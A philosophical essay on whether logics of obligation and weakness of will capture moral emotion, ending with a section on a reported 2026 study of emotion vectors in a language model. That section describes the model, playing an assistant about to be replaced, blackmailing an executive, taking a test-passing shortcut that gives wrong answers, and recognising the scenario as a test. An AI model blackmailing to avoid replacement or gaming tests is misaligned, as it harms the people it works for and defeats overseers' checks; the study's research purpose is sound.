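A logic cannot show that the states named in its formulas exist. After reading the two copies, an auditor could write B(t, O r) and D(t, c), but these formulas would fit a model with an unconnected habit for each kind of prompt as well as they would fit a model that acted on a desire against its judgement. To tell the two models apart, engineers would have to alter the network's internal states and check whether the state that produces "I ought to report" normally helps cause the model to send reports.

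## Does a formal account miss what moral failure is like?

The 2014 paper on robot akrasia begins with Jones, a man who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and sincerely wants not to. In the company of cheerful friends, he still has one highball after another until he collapses. Bringsjord and colleagues think a robot could have only an "intellectual" version of Jones's condition, because it would lack full conscious experience. They borrow the term from the philosopher John Pollock.

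They admit that this version omits the surge of emotion, which they have no hope of formalising. In the comment that Bringsjord and Giancola reprint, they call the condition about overriding "humbling, pure and simple".

The view that robots feel nothing is an assumption of the paper, not a result. Sceptics are invited in a footnote to treat the work as conditional on it. But none of the eight conditions mentions feeling, so someone who thinks robots could be conscious can use the same formulas.

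### Access and experience

The concession relies on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is *access*-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for directly controlling speech and action. In one of Block's examples, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his account, they experienced the noise all along but could not mention it or decide to close the window until noon.

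Block also imagined the reverse case. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often guess correctly what is there when someone prompts them. Block's imagined patient has learned to prompt himself. He knows that there is an X in front of him and can act on this knowledge, without any visual experience of the X.

A robot with intellectual akrasia would be in a similar position. The accounting assistant's judgement that it ought to report is access-conscious if the assistant can draw conclusions from it, state it when asked, and use it in choosing what to do. A sentence in a log that no other part of the program reads would not qualify. So an engineer who checks whether the judgement meets the functional standard is also checking much of what Block meant by access.

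The 2014 researchers describe overriding as an access-conscious structure, and hope eventually to prove that their implementation satisfies a formal version of Block's account. Their published conditions fall short of this because they require the assistant to have a belief and a desire, but do not require the belief to be available to whatever part of the program selects the next act. The researchers also want the structure to agree with Matthias Scheutz's framework for *phenomenal* consciousness in robots. That aim is hard to reconcile with their claim that only persons have full experience, unless robots could have some lesser kind.

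Later work from the same laboratory focuses on access consciousness. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues suggest that moral competence requires self-consciousness, since a mouse cannot say to itself that it ought to share its cheese. In their best-known demonstration, three Nao robots are told that two of them have received a "dumbing pill" that prevents speech, and an experimenter asks which pill each received. One robot says that it doesn't know, detects its own voice, and infers that it did not get the dumbing pill. The robot uses information about itself to correct its answer, but the result would have been the same whether or not it experienced anything when it heard its voice.

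Some philosophers reject the distinction. Daniel Dennett replied to Block that what we call experience may just be access to a lot of detailed information that influences us in many ways. If Dennett is right, a logic that fully described what an agent can access would leave nothing out, but on Block's view it would still miss experience, however detailed it was.

### Does giving in require a surge of emotion?

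In a footnote to "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), J. L. Austin complained that Plato and Aristotle had led philosophers to confuse giving in to temptation with losing control of oneself. His example is a diner who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert without snatching them from the dish or wolfing them down in front of his horrified colleagues. People often give in, Austin wrote, "with calm and even with finesse".

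Austin's example needs a small addition before it counts as akrasia. Austin says that the diner might conceivably be going against his principles, but questions whether he must be. If the diner sees nothing wrong with taking two portions, he is greedy but not weak-willed. But if we add that he thinks it unfair to whoever will go without, he acts against his judgement, and he can still do so calmly.

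The 2014 paper also gives some support to Austin. Jones "slips into a series of decisions", which sounds more like drifting than struggling. In the comment on overriding, the surge comes at the moment of defeat "or, for that matter, victory". If people feel the surge both when they resist and when they give in, it cannot distinguish weakness from strength of will.

Someone could still insist that even a calm agent must feel a slight pull. That is plausible for the diner, but it is a much weaker claim than that the agent must feel a surge. People also act on desires they hardly notice, as when they reach for their phone during a conversation. The lack of a surge is therefore not a good reason to deny that the accounting assistant is weak-willed.

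But some people do give in because they panic, so a description that omits the panic omits the cause of the act. A logic with graded desires could represent how strongly an emotion affects the agent's choice, but not what the emotion feels like.

### A formula for guilt is not guilt

In 1980, John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. Likewise, the formula for guilt, under which an agent believes that it could have avoided violating someone's standards, does not produce the pain of guilt. This is no objection to the formula, since a textbook can also describe fever accurately without causing one.

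The objection is stronger against the claim that a machine feels guilty because it runs the logic. Suppose the auditor's theorem prover derives that it has itself violated the manager's standards and could have avoided doing so, which makes "guilty" true of it. If nothing else about the prover changes, it has only classified itself as guilty and does not feel guilt.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can agree with Searle that the prover does not feel guilt. They take guilt to be whatever state results from believing that one has done wrong and leads to responses such as apology and repair, and the derived formula leads to neither. They would disagree with him about a machine in which some state did all this. The dispute is about whether simulated guilt is real guilt, as a simulated addition is a real addition, or only a model of it, as a simulated storm is only a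 model of a storm and makes nothing wet.

A version of the objection that is harder to answer grants that a description need not resemble what it describes, but holds that the formal account is incomplete. In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red. Similarly, someone who had never felt guilt could memorise every formula for it and still not know what it feels like.

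Probably no description, whether a formula or a novel, can convey a feeling to someone who has never had it, though a novel about guilt can remind other readers of their own. It is more reasonable to expect a logic to record that an agent feels something, what the feeling is about, how strong it is, and how long it lasts. Logicians could add an operator for this, as they did for belief. Most existing formulas for regret and guilt don't include this information.

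Whether a logic of obligation can leave out what moral failure feels like depends on which conclusions it is meant to support. Suppose two bookkeepers each fail to report an error, believe that this was wrong, apologise and correct the books. One is miserable about it and the other feels nothing. An auditor can derive that both broke the same rule and owed the same late report without any premise about their feelings. But the feelings may matter if the auditor also wants to derive which of them has suffered enough, or whose apology deserves forgiveness. If they do, a logic that omits them would also fail when judged by the inferences it supports.

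### Remorse as a way of understanding

Some philosophers think that an agent without feelings could not understand that it had done wrong. In *Good and Evil* (1991), Raimond Gaita argues that remorse is a form of moral understanding, not a painful side effect of it. A killer who asks in horror "What have I done?" is thinking of the person they killed. Gaita thinks it would be a parody of remorse if the killer answered that they had broken a principle all rational people would accept.

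The formula for guilt is open to this criticism because it describes a violation of the manager's standards and includes the manager, who relied on a wrong balance, only as the person who set them. An auditor could add a clause for the harm to her, but that would not satisfy Gaita. He holds that someone who could say "I wronged her" and feel nothing would not fully understand what they were saying.

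Robert Sparrow applies Gaita's work to machines in "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021). He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the person who faces it, and that nobody else can solve it for them the way an engineer might solve someone else's equation. He also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, advice to forgive an enemy carries more weight from someone who has had to forgive one. A machine has had no such life, and Sparrow concludes that engineers could give it only a shallow imitation of ethics.

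His second argument is strong against using a chatbot as a moral adviser. It matters less for the accounting assistant, because a report of a duplicate payment is equally useful whoever sends it.

Carissa Véliz's "Moral zombies" (2021) is a more direct threat to the idea of a weak-willed machine. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves just as a person does but experiences nothing. Véliz argues that algorithms are functionally like zombies, and that neither can be a moral agent:

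1. To be morally responsible, an agent must understand what it does to others.
2. To understand what it means to inflict pain, it must have felt pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

She writes that values would be at most items on a list to an algorithm, perhaps with numerical weights. If so, the assistant cannot act against its values, because it does not value anything. It would have one item for reporting and another, with a larger weight, for closing the task.

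Step 2 is the most doubtful. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz could reply that they have suffered in other ways, and that some experience of suffering is enough. Studies of psychopathic offenders, who tend to show little remorse, offer indirect evidence. In 1995, James Blair found that, unlike other offenders, they did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which suggests that a lack of feeling impairs understanding. But in 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a different version of Blair's test and found that offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Neither result shows much about a machine that feels nothing, because psychopaths do have feelings.

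Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered a functional alternative in 2004. They start from a "level of abstraction", the set of observable features someone chooses to consider. At a suitable level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can adapt the rules that govern those changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They separate accountability from responsibility, using search-and-rescue dogs as an example. A dog that finds a missing child is the source of a good act, and a trainer can correct a dog that bites, but people don't think the dog deserves moral blame.

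On this account, the assistant can be accountable for the missing report without feeling anything. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* finds the approach valuable but adds that engineering constrains the choice of level. A robot with a body can hit or obstruct people even if it isn't very intelligent, and an analysis of its software alone would miss this.

Floridi and Sanders may not disagree with Véliz about any fact. She could accept that the assistant causes harm and that engineers should correct it, and still refuse to call it a moral agent. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suggested in 2020 that philosophers should set this conceptual dispute aside and ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* likewise asks whether people's interactions with machines cause harm, leaving open whether the machines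 have moral or conscious capacities.

A manager at the accounting firm may have to decide whether to accept an apology from its assistant. When a human bookkeeper apologises, the manager learns something about how that person regards the failure and how likely it is to happen again. She learns neither from the assistant's apology unless it is connected to some state that changes what the assistant will do next time. She would do better to ask the engineers what they have changed.

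### Would a body make a difference?

The philosopher and legal scholar Andrej Zwitter bases a similar objection on the body. According to the Austrian magazine article *Gewissen lässt sich nicht installieren* ("Conscience cannot be installed"), published in Wiener, he argued in a 2026 paper that ethics grows out of human existence, including bodily life, vulnerability, emotion and membership of a community. He holds that machines without a body and social ties cannot be ethical in what he calls the strong sense, which requires real moral agency. They can be ethical only in a weak sense, in that engineers can train them to produce acceptable results. The article compares such a machine to a child who says sorry because his mother is standing next to him.

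Zwitter therefore allows for systems like the Pac-Man supervisor, which its makers also refuse to call a moral agent. He warns that saying a machine "wants" or "decides" can distract from the responsibility of the people who build and use it. Formulas carry the same risk as ordinary speech, because writing D c for a state of the assistant can make a design fault look like a character fault.

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* adds that human intelligence depends on each person's development and experiences, including an awareness of their own limits and of death. Arms and legs alone do not give a robot this background. Robert, the vengeful robot, had a body, but its injury was imaginary, and nothing was at stake for the machine.

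Others see the importance of the body as a reason to build different machines. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Joe Cruz argues that fully general intelligence will require a body, and that embodied machines will come to share basic parts of human morality, such as social coordination and respect for shared resources. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) outlines how care might develop in reinforcement-learning agents that can die:

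1. A vulnerable agent has to keep its own condition within certain limits and protect its ability to go on doing so.
2. To manage this for long among other agents, it needs accurate models of their bodies as well as its own.
3. It treats whatever it can reliably control as part of itself.
4. By making others more capable, it can extend the boundary of that self, and so come to have regard for them.

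The last step is the least secure. An agent that helps others because this keeps it alive has a reason to stop when helping no longer does so, whereas we expect an agent that cares about others to keep helping despite at least some inconvenience. But such an agent would be a better candidate for weakness of will than the accounting assistant. Its need for energy, for example, would persist across tasks and could conflict with what it judged it ought to do, while the assistant's "want" is only a state that favours closing one task. Even so, an observer could explain the embodied agent's behaviour by its need without knowing whether the need felt like hunger.

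### Can rules express what a good person sees?

A further objection concerns moral perception. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, writing on ethical expertise, describe how people acquire a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed set by an instructor, while an expert responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. The Dreyfuses think moral skill develops the same way. A child learns never to lie but, as an adult, can see that a particular lie would be kind. If they are right, a logic that derives acts from principles describes how a competent beginner behaves.

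John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can codify what virtue requires. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes strike that person as wrong. Suppose the finance manager's father dies on the morning the assistant finds its error. A considerate colleague would see at once that the report should go to her deputy.

Default rules can handle this case. The auditor adds a rule that the report goes to the deputy when the manager is on compassionate leave, and the more specific rule takes priority. He may then need an exception for a deputy who made the error himself, and another for a deputy who is new and easily alarmed. Default logic lets him add each exception without contradiction, whereas standard deontic logic would not. But somebody has to think of each exception, and the program has to recognise when it applies. McDowell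 could accept all these exceptions and reply that a considerate person can recognise further ones without having learned a list.

A machine learning system can go further by learning from examples to recognise such cases, without anyone stating what they have in common. In the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, the philosopher says that AI systems can find patterns of value in large data sets that people never could, because the systems do not share our habit of favouring our friends and excusing ourselves. He still thinks machines should only assist with moral decisions about how people want to live. He seems too confident that the systems are free of human bias, since people with those biases produced much of the data.

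If a network learned to judge as well as a considerate person, there would be a mechanical procedure for good moral judgement, though nobody could state it in moral terms. That might satisfy an engineer, but it would not give the auditor the premises he wanted to read and check in a logic.

The two methods can work together. A learned component could judge whether sending the report to the manager today would be cruel, and the logic could then derive from that judgment what the assistant ought to do. The Pac-Man supervisor divides the task the same way, except that people wrote its rules for what counts as eating a ghost. Any proof that the assistant acts permissibly would depend on the learned component judging cruelty correctly.

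Bringsjord has considered whether logicians could build robots with practical wisdom, which he describes as "holistic, affective, balanced, and creative". He admits this list is informal and offers only an initial formalisation. But not everyone who emphasises the body and the emotions thinks ethics must give up general rules. *Taking Embodiment Seriously in Ethics and Political Philosophy* accepts that ethical theory should take the body seriously, but rejects the claim that this requires abandoning universal principles.

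The objection also has less force against deontic logic than it would have against a complete moral code, because the logic does not specify which acts are obligatory. If someone sees, without using any rule, that they ought to tell the deputy but does not, Chisholm's problem arises for them just as it does for a bookkeeper with a manual.

McDowell's account of weakness causes more difficulty. He thinks desire clouds a weak-willed person's view of the situation, so they do not see it quite as a virtuous person does. In the virtuous person, the duty "silences" the attractions of the wrong act, so these no longer count as reasons at all. But B O r is true of both people, so the formula omits the difference that explains why only one of them acts well.

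Logicians can represent part of the difference between a strong-willed agent and a virtuous one. In Horty's framework, one default can outrank another, and some rules exclude a default from consideration altogether. A strong-willed assistant would weigh its desire to close the task against its duty and act on the stronger default. A virtuous one, as McDowell describes virtue, would exclude the desire as soon as it recognised its duty. Whether these formulas describe two kinds of machine depends on what happens inside the machines. The formulas also do not explain how the virtuous agent came to see the situation so clearly.

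### Emotion representations in a language model

Until recently, a discussion of emotion in machines had to rely mostly on imaginary robots. In April 2026, a team at Anthropic published experiments on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to 171 words for emotions and related states, including "guilty", "ashamed", "remorseful" and "regretful". They found each pattern as follows:

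1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, so that what remained was specific to one of them.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the activity along these vectors.

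To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by strengthening or weakening one vector as it worked. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a programming task, it has to add up lists of numbers faster than is normally possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail or the shortcut when steered by the same modest amount in each direction.

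| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The rate of cheating across seven impossible programming tasks rose from about 5% when the researchers greatly weakened "desperate" to about 70% when they greatly strengthened it. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version identified the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasant emotion in general does not explain the effect.

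These results suggest that this model has a measurable counterpart to part of what the 2014 researchers thought they could not capture. Unlike the operator D, the vectors have a strength, and it affects what the model does. A graded desire in a logic of moral weakness could therefore refer to something engineers can find and change, as the functional standard requires.

The transcripts also resemble several kinds of moral failure. With "desperate" strengthened, the model took the programming shortcut without visible emotion in its text, rather like Austin's diner. With "nervous" weakened, it blackmailed more often and with fewer moral reservations, in one case arguing that blackmail was justified. This looks more like a change of judgement than strict akrasia. With "calm" weakened, it called its own plan blackmail and chose it anyway, which is closer to what Augustine described.

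But steering is an outside intervention, much like the virus that made a robot attack the comrade it meant to help. It shows that a vector can cause an act, but not that the model acted on its own desire. The unsteered runs are better evidence on that point. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run 50 times, the versions that led to more blackmail tended to produce more "desperate" activity even before the model began its reply.

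*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes that the vectors might represent situations instead of emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so stories about desperate characters are also about people running out of options. A vector from such stories could represent "no legitimate way to reach the goal is left", and strengthening it would still make the model more likely to cheat. The paper argues that both explanations predict most of the published results, because the method will pick up anything that regularly accompanies an emotion in the stories. To separate them, researchers would need cases where a character is calm despite having no options left, or desperate despite still having a good one.

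Zwitter prefers to explain blackmail without appealing to emotion. Wiener quotes him as calling it a structural consequence of goal-directed optimisation, not a sign of malice. This explanation does not rule out the vectors, since optimisation may work through them, but it makes blackmail alone poor evidence of desperation.

Neither explanation shows whether the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that they do not address subjective experience. Steering can show that the model uses some information in choosing its words and actions, which is evidence about what Block calls access consciousness. But the same results would be possible whether or not the model had subjective experience.

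Other findings make it hard to treat an active vector as the model's own feeling. The "guilty" vector responds when a user writes that they forgot their mother's birthday, and the researchers found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The vectors also follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can use earlier text to reactivate the same emotion vector, and the researchers leave open whether this differs meaningfully from a lasting emotion.

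How much these findings matter depends on which theory of emotion one accepts. Someone who thinks that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, such as a racing heart, will conclude that the model has no emotions. A functionalist will want to know whether the model's states do enough of what emotions do in people, and might regard the steering results as initial evidence that they do. The experiments can't be used to choose between these theories, because both are consistent with all the data.

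Engineers could test the functional part of guilt by looking for activity along the "guilty" vector just after the accounting assistant closes its task. They could then strengthen or weaken that activity and see whether the assistant becomes more or less likely to send a late report. They would also have to check that the vector was not simply responding to the word "error" in the file. If the late reports depended on the vector, the formula for guilt would have a counterpart in the machine that leads to repair, which it now lacks. The engineers would still not know whether the assistant felt guilt.
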